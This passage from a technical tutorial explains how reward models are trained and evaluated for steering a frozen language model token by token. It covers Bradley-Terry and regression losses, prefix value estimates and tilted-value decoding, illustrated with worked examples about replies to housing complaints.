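For graded scores, the classes are the bins of a histogram, and the score is the sum of each bin's value times its probability. The supervisors' five marks would make natural bins. A reply that splits opinion evenly between the lowest and highest marks scores 0.5, and so does a reply that everyone finds middling. The builder can tell them apart by looking at the bin probabilities.

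Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which this approach led to better decisions than squared error. However, it may need more data, because when the correct score is 5, the loss penalizes a prediction of 4 as much as a prediction of 1. The model therefore has to learn the distances between bins from examples, and Song and Bahri note that this takes more data as the number of bins grows. When they estimated a bell curve from 16,384 samples, about 32 bins gave the lowest error.

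### The Bradley-Terry loss and what it leaves open

The Bradley-Terry loss, the usual choice for learning from comparisons, needs no target scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

and minimises −log P for the response that won. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time. The formula takes its name from two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952.

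The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding the same constant, such as 10, to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the differences unchanged, so training can't determine that constant. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) prove in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that with enough comparisons the learned scores approach the true ones up to such a constant.

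The same constant also has no effect on steering. If every reward for a prompt rises by c, every term p(y|x) · exp(β · r) in the tilted distribution is multiplied by exp(β · c). Z, the sum of those terms, is multiplied by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

The size of the gaps between rewards matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. In the earlier example of three replies about a leak, steering with β at 3 made the reply naming a time 1.4 times as likely as the bare acknowledgement. Doubling the rewards would make it 11 times as likely.

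In Bradley-Terry training, the gap between the scores of two outputs depends on how often people disagree about which is better. If they always agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. The final gap then depends on when training stops, so anyone steering with such a model has to tune β again after each training run.

| Loss | Best prediction for labels 0, 0 and 1 | What it leaves undetermined |
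|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1/3 | How far the labels disagreed |
| Smooth L1, threshold 1 | 1/3 | How far the labels disagreed |
| Binary cross-entropy | 1/3 | How far graded labels disagreed |
| Classification into bins | 2/3 on 0 and 1/3 on 1, so a score of 1/3 | Differences within a bin |
| Bradley-Terry | None without a second response | A constant for each prompt, and the size of the gaps if comparisons never conflict |

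The missing constant matters when the system needs an absolute judgement, such as whether the best draft is good enough to send. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that a single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning as a probability and that absolute judgements need a further calibration step. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that their regression model's scores mostly stayed within the 0 to 4 range of its labels, while their best Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7.

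### Which loss works better

To compare the two approaches fairly, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and responses. They trained reward models from a version of Llama with 70 billion weights and tested them on RewardBench, whose 2,985 tasks check whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 per cent, Bradley-Terry training scored 91.5, and a version of Bradley-Terry that gave more weight to pairs with a strong preference scored 92.7. They conclude that the choice of loss matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the labels. Training by regression first and then on weighted comparisons scored 93.7.

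Smaller networks may benefit more from regression, which is relevant here because the reward models used for steering are usually small. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression had a large advantage across a pool of language models, but a smaller one for the stronger models.

Other evidence favours comparisons. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trained models to judge single steps of maths solutions. Pairwise training cut the share of wrong steps judged correct from 67.3 to 61.8 per cent. According to the paper, cross-entropy does worse because it pushes the score of an almost correct step all the way to 0, when keeping it below the correct step's score would be enough.

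Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pointwise or Pairwise* when a reward model should do better trained on individual scores and when on the differences between them. Scores often contain an offset that depends on the prompt and not on the response. For example, one supervisor may mark strictly, or replies about evictions may get low marks however good they are. A model trained on individual scores makes errors if it can't represent these offsets. Training on the difference between two scores for the same prompt avoids this, because the offset cancels. But differences discard the absolute level of the scores, which is useful information when there are no such offsets and few informative pairs.

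Lee and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses to each, scored by three existing reward models. They trained simple scorers with squared error, either on the scores or on differences between scores for the same prompt, and measured how far the response each scorer chose fell short of the best available. Training on differences worked better once each training prompt had at least 64 scored responses. With 512, it reduced the shortfall by 10 to 24 per cent.

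Few builders have 64 labels per prompt. The housing association has only one reply per complaint, so it can't compare replies to the same complaint. Sun and colleagues argue that replies can also be compared across prompts, but then the prompts' offsets don't cancel. Squared error is the sensible starting point for the association, and it also keeps the scores on the supervisors' scale.

### Small heads on stored activations

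A builder can also keep a network's weights fixed and train only the value head. The builder runs each training response through the network once and stores the resulting hidden states (also called activations). Training the head on them takes little computation, so it is easy to try other losses or targets. The network can be the frozen model itself if its hidden states are accessible. Lee and colleagues trained their scorers on hidden states from the same Llama model that had written the responses.

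Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed this approach further in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights as reward models on 95,017 pairs of responses, using LoRA and the Bradley-Terry loss, and then froze the weights. For each response, they took the hidden states from six layers, at the token that ends the response and averaged over the answer's tokens. In the smaller model, this gives 30,720 numbers per response.

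Five heads take these numbers as input, and each scores one quality: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage or fidelity to context. Each head computes a weighted sum and compresses it into the range from 1 to 5. Two language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, each rated 18,800 responses from 1 to 5 on all five qualities. Each head was trained separately, with Smooth L1 loss, to predict the average of the two models' ratings for its quality. The final reward is the unweighted average of the five heads' scores.

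| Version | Average accuracy, 4 billion weights | Average accuracy, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| Heads on the original Qwen3, without LoRA | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Reward model from the LoRA stage, without the heads | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| Last layer only | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| One head trained on the average target | 65.9% | 67.0% |

These are averages over four benchmarks that test whether a reward model ranks better responses higher. The best conventional reward model in the comparison, also with 8 billion weights, averaged 64.7 per cent. The smaller ProbeRM matched that without LoRA training, so most of the useful information was already in the ordinary language model's hidden states. A builder with little computing power could start with a single head on the last layer of an unmodified model, although the study didn't test that exact combination.

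The separate heads are meant to show why a response scored badly. To test this, Wang, Wu and colleagues had a language model worsen one quality at a time in 200 good responses, and people checked the edits. The matching head's score fell most in every case, but the heads overlap. Damage to clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 on the five-point scale and the compliance score by 0.86. Damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15. The edits may have differed in severity, but if they were comparable, steering with the average score would reward clear writing much more than correct facts.

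The five qualities come from only 70 pairs of general chat responses, so someone with a different task would need to choose others. The benchmarks measure only how responses are ranked, not the size of the gaps between them.

### Checks before use

The simplest check is the average squared error on held-out inputs. The number means little alone, so the builder should compare it with the error from always predicting the average target. A low error can still hide a useless model, as in this example with two complaints and two replies to each:

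| Complaint | Reply | Target | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping tap | 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Dripping tap | 2 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Eviction notice | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Eviction notice | 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Always predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.125. Model A's error is 0.0036, which is 97 per cent lower, yet it scores the worse reply higher for both complaints. It has learned to score replies about taps above replies about evictions. Model B's error is 0.0625, about 17 times Model A's, but it ranks both pairs correctly. It also predicts the exact difference in score between the two replies in each pair, so it would steer the language model just as the true scores would.

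The builder therefore needs to measure ranking accuracy, which is how often the model correctly orders two candidates for the same input. Model A orders 0 of the 2 pairs correctly, and Model B orders both correctly. Including pairs from different complaints would raise Model A's result to 4 out of 6 and hide the fault. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) recommends a pairwise measure over squared error for best-of-K, because multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes the squared error but not the choice of response.

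Centred error, which Lee and colleagues analyse, is a better measure for token-level steering. For each input, it subtracts the average prediction from the predictions and the average target from the targets before computing the squared error. Model B's centred error is zero. Model A's is 0.0036, worse than the 0.0025 from giving both replies to a complaint the same score.

These checks need several scored candidates per input, which the housing association would have to collect. For example, supervisors could score four of the frozen model's drafts for each of 100 held-out complaints, which gives 600 pairs of drafts.

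The last check is calibration. The builder groups held-out responses by predicted score and compares each group's average prediction with its average target. Responses with predictions between 0.7 and 0.8 should have targets averaging about 0.75. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that always predicts the overall average is perfectly calibrated.

The calibration of the gaps between scores affects the choice of β. If real differences between replies to the same complaint are on average half as large as predicted, halving β corrects for this. The calibration of the scores' overall level matters only for decisions that depend on a score's absolute value. Suppose the association passes a complaint to a person whenever the best draft scores below 0.4. Model B ranks replies perfectly, but it would give the better eviction reply 0.45, so the system would send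 a reply whose true score is 0.2.

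## Scoring a response before it is finished

A supervisor marks only finished replies, but token-level steering has to choose each token while the reply is incomplete. For example, the reply so far may be "Sorry about the leak. A plumber will", which could continue with "come at nine on Tuesday" or "be in touch in due course". The reply's quality depends on the continuation, so the system needs a prefix value, a number that represents how good the finished reply will be if generation continues from that point.

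A builder can avoid prefix values by picking the best of several complete responses, but the search may already have dropped the good ones. Li and colleagues studied this using beam search on film dialogue. In long replies, the few partial texts that survived often differed only in punctuation or small changes to words, so choosing among them at the end helped little. Scoring partial replies during the search beat choosing at the end by 0.18 BLEU points on long replies and 0.03 on short ones. This is weak evidence, since all the BLEU scores were about 2 or lower and plain beam search did slightly better than either method on long replies.

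### Why training on finished texts isn't enough

Any reward model can score a prefix of a response, and a steering method called ARGS uses those scores directly. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this is unreliable, because a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses alone may give a prefix any score.

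A response's score can be written as a sum of contributions, one per token, so a prefix's score is the sum so far. The loss constrains only the total. For a response of twenty tokens, infinitely many sets of twenty contributions give the same total. In the extreme case, the last token contributes the whole score and every other token contributes 0. Such a model can rank finished responses perfectly, but steering with it changes nothing until the final token. The same reasoning applies to squared error on finished texts, because that loss doesn't include prefixes either.

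The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network might still generalise sensibly from finished texts to unfinished ones. Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They cut some pairs at 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their length, left the rest whole, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model's scores matched their choices on 80 per cent of the whole pairs and on 43 to 50 per cent of the cut ones, which is no better than guessing. These figures are rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

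A larger test had similar results. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained standard reward models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. These models ranked 84 to 94 per cent of held-out pairs correctly from the full responses, but only 48 to 60 per cent from the first halves. One likely cause is that standard training uses only the output at the token that ends the response, so the value head never learns to score the hidden states of other tokens.

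There is some evidence that full-response reward models can score partial responses. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* applied one to partial responses to 50 prompts and found that the partial scores correlated more strongly with the final ones as the text grew. Some of that rise is inevitable, because a long prefix contains most of the finished text. If the calculation pooled different prompts, some of the correlation could also come from differences between prompts, as with the reward model that could tell prompts about taps from prompts about evictions but not good replies from bad. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, compared responses to the same prompt. Existing reward models gave the preferred response's prefix the higher score in 57 per cent of pairs after five tokens and 60 per cent after fifty. No model could reach 100 per cent after five tokens, when two replies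 may still be identical, but these models seem safe to use only late in a response, if at all.

### Four values for the same prefix

Before training a model to score prefixes, the builder has to decide what the score should mean. Suppose a finished reply earns a reward of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and the prefix is "Sorry about the leak. A plumber will". Half the replies in the association's archive that begin this way are good, but the frozen model often makes vague promises and finishes this reply well only 10 per cent of the time. The score could therefore be 0.5 or 0.1, depending on whether it predicts the average reward for archived replies or for the frozen model's own.

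| Prefix value | Definition | Value for this prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Data average | Average target score of labelled texts that begin this way | 0.5 |
| Expected reward | Average reward if the frozen model finishes the text | 0.1 |
| Best completion | Highest reward that any completion would earn | 1 |
| Tilted value | (1/β) · log E[exp(β · r)], averaged over the frozen model's completions | 0.55 at β = 5 |

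The first of these depends on who wrote the archive, and the second depends on the frozen model. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses expected reward. When the reward is yes-or-no, this is the probability that the finished text will be safe. Scoring by the best completion does not account for how likely anyone is to write it.

The tilted value follows from the tilted distribution. Call the prefix u and a possible next token t. The probability that a response from the tilted distribution begins with u is the sum of p(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x) over all responses y that begin with u. Taking out the probability of u itself leaves an average over the frozen model's ways of finishing it:

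p*(u|x) = p(u|x) · E[exp(β · r) | u] / Z(x)

The same formula holds for the longer prefix ut. Dividing the formula for ut by the one for u gives the probability of the next token, and Z(x) cancels:

p*(t|x, u) = p(t|x, u) · E[exp(β · r) | ut] / E[exp(β · r) | u]

The denominator is the same for every next token. Exact steering therefore multiplies the frozen model's probability for t by E[exp(β · r) | ut] and rescales. Token-level steering uses a factor of the form exp(β · V), which equals this one when V is (1/β) · log E[exp(β · r) | ut].

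For the plumber prefix with β at 5, the average is 0.9 · exp(0) + 0.1 · exp(5), or 15.74. Its logarithm is 2.76, and dividing by 5 gives a tilted value of 0.55. This is well above the expected reward of 0.1 because steering will continue after this token. The tilted distribution ends the reply well with probability 14.84/15.74, or 94 per cent, so its expected reward is 0.94. Its KL divergence from the frozen model is 1.96. The steering objective divides this by 5 and subtracts the result, 0.39, from the expected reward, which again gives 0.55. The tilted value is therefore the best result the objective can reach from this prefix. It is 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.77 at β = 10. As β increases from near zero, the tilted value rises from the expected reward towards the reward of the best completion.

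Steering by expected reward and steering by tilted value can favour different prefixes. Suppose another prefix always leads to a reply with a reward of 0.3, so its expected reward and tilted value are both 0.3. At β = 5, steering by expected reward multiplies the odds of the plumber prefix against this one by 0.37, while steering by tilted value multiplies them by 3.5.

Mudgal and colleagues nevertheless steer by expected reward, and they prove that this is optimal for their token-by-token objective. That objective is based on the expected reward if the frozen model wrote everything after the current token without steering. In practice the later tokens are steered too, but assuming otherwise makes the value much easier to learn. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) notes more generally that distributions built only from prefix scores are easy to compute but don't usually match the distribution defined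 over whole responses. Rashid and colleagues note that an exact match requires a sum over every possible completion, which is as impractical as computing Z.

For yes-or-no rewards, the tilted value is (1/β) · log(1 + q · (exp(β) − 1)), where q is the probability that the finished text is good. A builder can train a model to predict q and convert its output for any β. For graded rewards, the model can predict a probability for each bin of a reward histogram. The builder then averages exp(β · r) over the bins, takes the log and divides by β. Averaging the rewards before exponentiating gives a lower answer.

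### Copying the final label to every prefix

The easiest way to get training targets for prefixes is to give every prefix the label of the finished text. If a comment has a toxicity of 0.8, its first word gets a target of 0.8, and so do its first two words. Many of these targets are wrong for the individual prefix, but training with squared error teaches the model to predict the average label of the training texts that begin with that prefix.

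Deng and Raffel trained their reward model this way, with weights that grow along the text. For a text of l tokens, the loss is

loss = Σ i · (rᵢ − s)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where rᵢ is the prediction after token i and s is the label. With four tokens the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the label is 1 and the predictions are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.073, compared with 0.115 if all four counted equally. The first word of a comment says little about how toxic the whole will be, so most of the error there is unavoidable, and the weights stop it from dominating the training. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, which means that one pass over a comment yields a prediction at every token.

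Because the formula makes each text's weights add up to one, a prefix counts for more in a short text than in a long one. Suppose a ten-token comment with a label of 1 and a twenty-token comment with a label of 0 share their first five tokens. On those tokens, the short comment gets 3.8 times the weight of the long one, so the best prediction is 0.79 instead of the 0.5 that equal weights would give. If toxic comments in the data are shorter than harmless ones, the model will score openings as more toxic than they are. Someone whose labels vary with length could divide the weights by a fixed number instead.

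Copied labels require no text from the frozen model, so the same scorer can work with several frozen models. The drawback is that the labels reflect endings written by people. Staff who began a response with "A plumber will" had often just booked a plumber. The frozen model hasn't booked one, so the scorer may rate that opening too highly when the model writes it.

### Finishing the text with the frozen model

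A builder can train a score predictor by letting the frozen model finish partial texts and scoring the results. For their 2017 predictor, Li and colleagues sampled a next word from the model, completed the text by beam search, and used the finished text's BLEU or ROUGE score as the target. Steering with the predictions raised BLEU on German-English translation from 27.9 to 28.3 for a strong model and from 18.9 to 19.7 for a weaker one. ROUGE-2 on headlines rose from 12.2 to 13.2.

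Beam search looks for a highly probable ending, so these targets differ from expected reward. If the most probable ending to the plumber reply is vague, the target is 0 nearly every time, even though one ending in ten is good.

Sampling the ending avoids this, and Mudgal and colleagues recast *FUDGE* as a method that does so. The frozen model writes one complete response to each training prompt, the reward model scores it, and every prefix gets that score as its target. The loss is an unweighted version of Deng and Raffel's, but the best prediction is the expected reward, because the frozen model wrote the endings. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, training on these single samples leads to the same kind of solution as training on the true expected rewards.

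The targets are noisy. For the plumber prefix, nine samples in ten give 0 and one gives 1, so the network has to average over many similar prefixes to arrive at 0.1. Averaging ten rollouts from the same prefix would reduce the target's typical error from 0.3 to about 0.09. *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* (2026) trains a model with 7 billion weights on such averages, to score a frozen model's partly finished reasoning before the frozen model writes any code. However, ten rollouts from each prefix of a 200-token response would take 2,000 completions, whereas copying one response's score to all its prefixes takes a single sample.

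The builder can also use rollouts to train the network to estimate the tilted value. The network predicts exp(β · r) instead of r, and the builder takes the logarithm of the prediction and divides by β. With β at 5, the targets for the plumber prefix are 1 in 90% of rollouts and 148 in the other 10%, so they are much noisier than the raw rewards. If rewards are only 0 or 1, predicting q and converting it works better.

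### Learning from the next token's value

A prefix's expected reward equals the average of the expected rewards one token later, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities:

V(u) = Σ p(t|x, u) · V(ut)

At the end of the response, V is the reward itself. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this a Bellman equation, and CD-Q, the method Mudgal and colleagues propose, uses it to make training targets. Suppose that only three words can follow the plumber prefix:

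| Next word | Frozen probability | Current prediction of V |
|---|---|---|
| "call" | 60% | 0.05 |
| "contact" | 30% | 0.10 |
| "come" | 10% | 0.40 |

The target for the prefix is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40, which is 0.10. The training step moves the prefix's prediction towards this target while holding the target fixed. Only finished responses receive real rewards, but as training continues, those rewards affect the predictions for earlier and earlier prefixes.

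The target averages over every possible next token, so it doesn't depend on how a single rollout happens to turn out. The builder can also train on text that the frozen model didn't write, such as the association's archive, if the frozen model's probabilities are available. But the targets are the network's own predictions, so early errors can spread. Mudgal and colleagues note that a modified version of the procedure provably converges.

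The researchers who developed CD-Q found that both it and their version of *FUDGE* were worse than an ordinary reward model at judging finished text. On held-out pairs of chatbot responses, each prefix scorer picked the preferred response 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the ordinary model. The researchers blame noisy training data. When the reward was the length of the response, CD-Q's predictions for finished responses were much less noisy than those of *FUDGE*.

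Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue that a prefix should not be scored by its expected reward. In their example, one prefix leads to a response with a reward of 6 half the time and to one with a reward of −6 the other half. Another prefix always leads to a reward of 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so the prefix of the best response gets the lower score. They reason that the goal is to improve on the frozen model, so a prefix's value shouldn't depend on how that model would continue it.

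Their alternative replaces the average in the Bellman equation with a maximum:

V(u) = max V(ut), taken over all possible next tokens t

In the table above, the target would be 0.40. Because the constraint applies at every token, it carries the reward of the best ending back to the start of the text. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of complete responses and the squared difference between the two sides of the constraint on prefixes of the preferred responses. Finding the maximum would normally take one run of the reward model per vocabulary token, so Rashid and colleagues built a model that scores all next tokens at once. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix scores higher than the opening of the best response.

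The objection to expected reward is sound for a system that keeps steering, but scoring a prefix by its best completion overcorrects. In the example with rewards of 6, −6 and 4, the tilted value, like the best completion, favours the risky prefix once β exceeds about 0.34. Below that, it favours the safe prefix, because steering is too weak to avoid the bad ending reliably. If the frozen model ends the plumber reply well only once in a million attempts, the best completion still scores 1, while the tilted value at β = 5 falls to about 0.00003. Steering by the best completion would then push the reply towards an opening that the frozen model almost never finishes well. Prediction errors make this worse, because the highest of thousands of noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate.

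### Starting from preference pairs

Many builders have preference pairs but no scores. Rashid and colleagues (2024) cut both responses in each pair to the same length, keep the original label, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss. Given enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores reflects how often responses beginning with the first are preferred to responses beginning with the second in that data.

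That makes it similar to the data average, with the same weakness. In the 2025 paper's example, the best response has the same opening as two poor ones. Each of the three is compared once, with the same fourth response, which has a different opening. The best response wins and the two poor ones lose, so the shared opening wins only one comparison in three, and the model learns to score it below the other opening.

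The 2025 paper also compared several kinds of prefix score on summaries of Reddit posts. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights wrote the summaries, and a separate full-response reward model graded 100 of them for each method.

| Prefix scores | Average reward | Minutes to generate |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model alone) | 0.98 | 2 |
| Full-response reward model, used on prefixes | 1.46 | 32 |
| Bradley-Terry on cut pairs | 1.56 | 31 |
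| Expected reward | 1.15 | 29 |
| Best completion | 2.05 | 5 |

The best-completion method's lead is probably real, since the standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.19. The method also matched two methods that retrain the language model. It isn't clear how much of the lead comes from using the maximum, because the method also changed the network's design. That design makes the method faster, since the other methods ran their reward model about ten times per token.

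Training on cut pairs gained only 0.10 over the untouched reward model here, which is within the error. The method had looked better in 2024, when GPT-2 Large wrote the summaries and the average reward rose from 1.57 to 2.06 with the same greedy decoding. On chatbot dialogue, the 2024 gain was small, from −0.97 to −0.88, and not statistically significant. The method may have done better on Reddit summaries because they are only a sentence or two long, so even a short prefix reveals a lot about the whole summary.

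*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model as the reward model and defines a response's reward as the sum of the log-probabilities that this model gives to its tokens. The reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of complete responses, so it learns to give preferred responses a higher total log-probability. Each token's log-probability then serves as its reward, and one forward pass gives the rewards of all possible next tokens.

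A response's total reward could be divided among its tokens in many ways, but requiring the next-token probabilities to add up to one at every step leaves only one possible set of token rewards. Suppose that only four two-token responses exist, AC, AD, BC and BD, and that their values of exp(r) are 6, 2, 1 and 1. A language model that matches these proportions must give the responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. It must therefore give A a probability of 0.8 as the first token, and C a probability of 0.75 after A.

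Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect steering. The proof concerns whole responses, but GenARM multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them at every token, which generally produces a somewhat different distribution from the tilted one. They report that GenARM clearly outperformed earlier methods for steering a frozen model and matched direct preference optimisation, a common way of retraining one. They also used a reward model with 7 billion weights to guide a frozen model with 70 billion.

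### Making prefix scores agree with final scores

Xie and colleagues set out two requirements for a prefix scorer. "Score consistency" means that if one response scores higher than another, its prefixes score higher too. "Preference consistency" means that prefix scores match how people would judge the prefixes themselves. Score consistency is too strict to hold literally, because if one prefix can lead to both the best and the worst response, and another leads to a middling one, the two prefixes must have equal scores.

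Their method, SP-PRM, trains on cut pairs but filters them first. A larger reward model, trained on full responses, scores both prefixes in each pair. SP-PRM drops the pair if the losing response's prefix scores higher, and otherwise gives the pair more weight the wider the gap. A gap near 0 gives a weight of 1.4, and a gap of 2 gives 2.7. Reward models trained on full responses score prefixes badly, but Xie and colleagues found that strong ones agreed with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 about prefixes more than 65 per cent of the time.

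In most of Xie and colleagues' dialogue tests, training the reward model on cut pairs without the filter gave worse results than using the original model. When they steered Llama 3 with 8 billion weights token by token on chatbot dialogue, the original reward model achieved an average reward of 2.72. Unfiltered training lowered this to 2.62, while SP-PRM, which filters the pairs, raised it to 2.85. Unfiltered training also sometimes produced repetitive text such as "Stir stir stir". Given these findings and the mixed results of Rashid and colleagues, training on unfiltered cut pairs is risky for long responses.

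Token-level steering with a full-response reward model lowered accuracy on school maths problems. A frozen model with 1 billion weights solved 54.0 per cent of the problems unaided and 45.5 per cent with this steering. SP-PRM raised the score to 52.5 per cent, still slightly worse than no steering. A model with 3 billion weights showed the same pattern, solving 61.5 per cent unaided, 55.0 per cent with the full-response reward model and 61.0 per cent with SP-PRM.

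Nikulkov keeps the ordinary loss on complete pairs and adds two terms for prefixes. The first is the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score, and the second is the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. In both, training adjusts the earlier score and holds the later one fixed. The first term works like a rollout target and the second like a Bellman target, except that the model's own final score replaces the missing label. Neither term requires new model parts or data.

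The table shows how often each type of reward model ranked held-out pairs correctly, using either the full responses or only their first halves. ImplicitPRM is an earlier method that, like GenARM, computes its score from token log-probabilities.

| Weights | Standard | Nikulkov's method | ImplicitPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 83.9% / 48.0% | 84.2% / 63.5% | 78.2% / 73.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5% / 52.3% | 86.5% / 57.6% | 79.8% / 75.3% |
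| 4 billion | 90.3% / 50.4% | 89.7% / 78.1% | 83.3% / 78.0% |
| 8 billion | 90.3% / 52.0% | 90.4% / 74.3% | 83.0% / 77.8% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% / 60.1% | 93.6% / 88.7% | 83.4% / 79.7% |
| 32 billion | 93.5% / 60.1% | 93.6% / 88.9% | 82.6% / 78.3% |

With large reward models, the added terms make scores for half a response nearly as accurate as scores for a whole one, without reducing final accuracy. They help much less with the small models that builders usually prefer for steering, and log-probabilities give better scores halfway through. The terms also need small weights. In tests with Llama 3.1 using only the first term, final accuracy was 92.7 per cent at a weight of 0.01 but fell to 72.8 per cent at a weight of 1.

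The scores can also locate mistakes. When a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, the score from Nikulkov's model fell sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in maths solutions, a version trained only on final answers scored 44.9, against 43.2 for the best version of ImplicitPRM. A much larger model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, so labels for final answers are still a poor substitute for step labels where step labels exist.

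Nikulkov used the scores to retrain language models, not to steer frozen ones. The scores also approximate an average over the preference data, because the endings come from that data. A builder who wants expected reward could apply the same two terms to responses sampled from the frozen model.

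## Adjusting the frozen model's choice of each token

A reward model that can score unfinished text can steer the frozen model while it generates text. Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding is the simplest such method, and most later methods keep its basic loop but change one or two steps.

### One step of the loop

To write each token, the system goes through six steps:

1. The frozen model reads the prompt and the prefix and computes its logits.
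2. The system keeps the k tokens with the highest logits and drops the rest of the vocabulary.
3. It adds each of these k tokens to the prefix, and the reward model scores the k results.
4. It multiplies each score by β and adds the product to that token's logit.
5. The softmax function turns the k adjusted logits into probabilities.
6. The system samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and starts again, unless the token ends the response.

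Suppose the housing association's reply so far is "Sorry about the leak. We will", and k is 3.

| Next word | Frozen probability | Score | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "look" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| "ring" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| "repair" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

The calculation for the last column starts with the logarithms of the frozen probabilities, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. These can replace the logits because they differ from them only by a constant, which the softmax cancels. Adding five times each score gives 0.49, 2.30 and 2.20. Exponentiating gives 1.63, 9.93 and 9.00, and dividing each by their sum, 20.57, gives the new probabilities.

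Some systems take the token with the highest adjusted logit instead of sampling. Steering then affects the output only when β is large enough to put a different token first. In this example, the system picks "look" when β is below about 1.4, "ring" when it is between about 1.4 and 5.5, and "repair" when it is higher.

The cutoff k limits which tokens steering can choose. If k were 2, the system could not write "repair" at this point, however high its reward score. The cutoff also helps exclude tokens that make no sense in context but get an abnormally high score from the reward model.

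Deng and Raffel used values of β from 10 to 300 to reduce toxicity, with reward scores between 0 and 1. Such large values are reasonable because a single token usually changes the predicted toxicity of a comment very little. If two candidates score 0.95 and 0.94, a β of 5 multiplies the odds of the better one by only 1.05, while a β of 100 multiplies them by 2.7. A β that works well with one reward model may therefore work poorly with another.

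### What the rule optimises

Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for a particular objective. For a prefix u, choose the distribution q over the next token t that maximises

E[V(ut)] − V(u) − (1/β) · KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the frozen model's next-token distribution, E is the average over tokens drawn from q, and V is the expected reward if the frozen model finishes the text. The unique solution is

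q(t|x, u) = p(t|x, u) · exp(β · V(ut)) / Z(u)

This is the loop above with expected reward as the prefix value. The proof for whole responses works here too, with tokens in place of responses and V in place of the reward, because V(u) doesn't depend on q. The system can compute Z(u), which is a sum over the vocabulary. If the system first cuts the vocabulary to k tokens, the theorem applies to the distribution over those k tokens.

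The objective adjusts each token as if the rest of the reply would be unsteered. Suppose the frozen model opens a reply in one of two ways, with equal probability. After the first opening, the next token is equally likely to lead to a reward of 1 or 0. The second opening always leads to a reward of 0.5. Both openings have an expected reward of 0.5, so the rule leaves their probabilities unchanged at any β and steers only the tokens that follow.

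With β at 5, the rule's average reward is 0.75. The tilted distribution would choose the first opening 86 per cent of the time, because steering will almost always lead to the good ending, and its average reward would be 0.92. Its KL divergence from the frozen model is higher, at 0.85 against 0.33, but it still scores better on the whole-response objective, at 0.75 against 0.68.

Steering by the tilted value would reproduce the tilted distribution exactly, because that value accounts for the steering of later tokens. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Q♯* that the tilted value is the right quantity for the usual objective with a KL penalty, and that steering by expected reward does not solve that objective in general. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) presents steering by expected reward as a solution, but the derivation of the tilted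 value supports Zhou, Wang and colleagues.

It is less clear how much the difference matters in practice. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, Q♯, which steers by the tilted value, reached higher accuracy at a lower KL divergence than two methods that steer by expected reward. But Q♯ also uses different training data and a different loss, as it is trained to predict a distribution of rewards while the other two minimise squared error.

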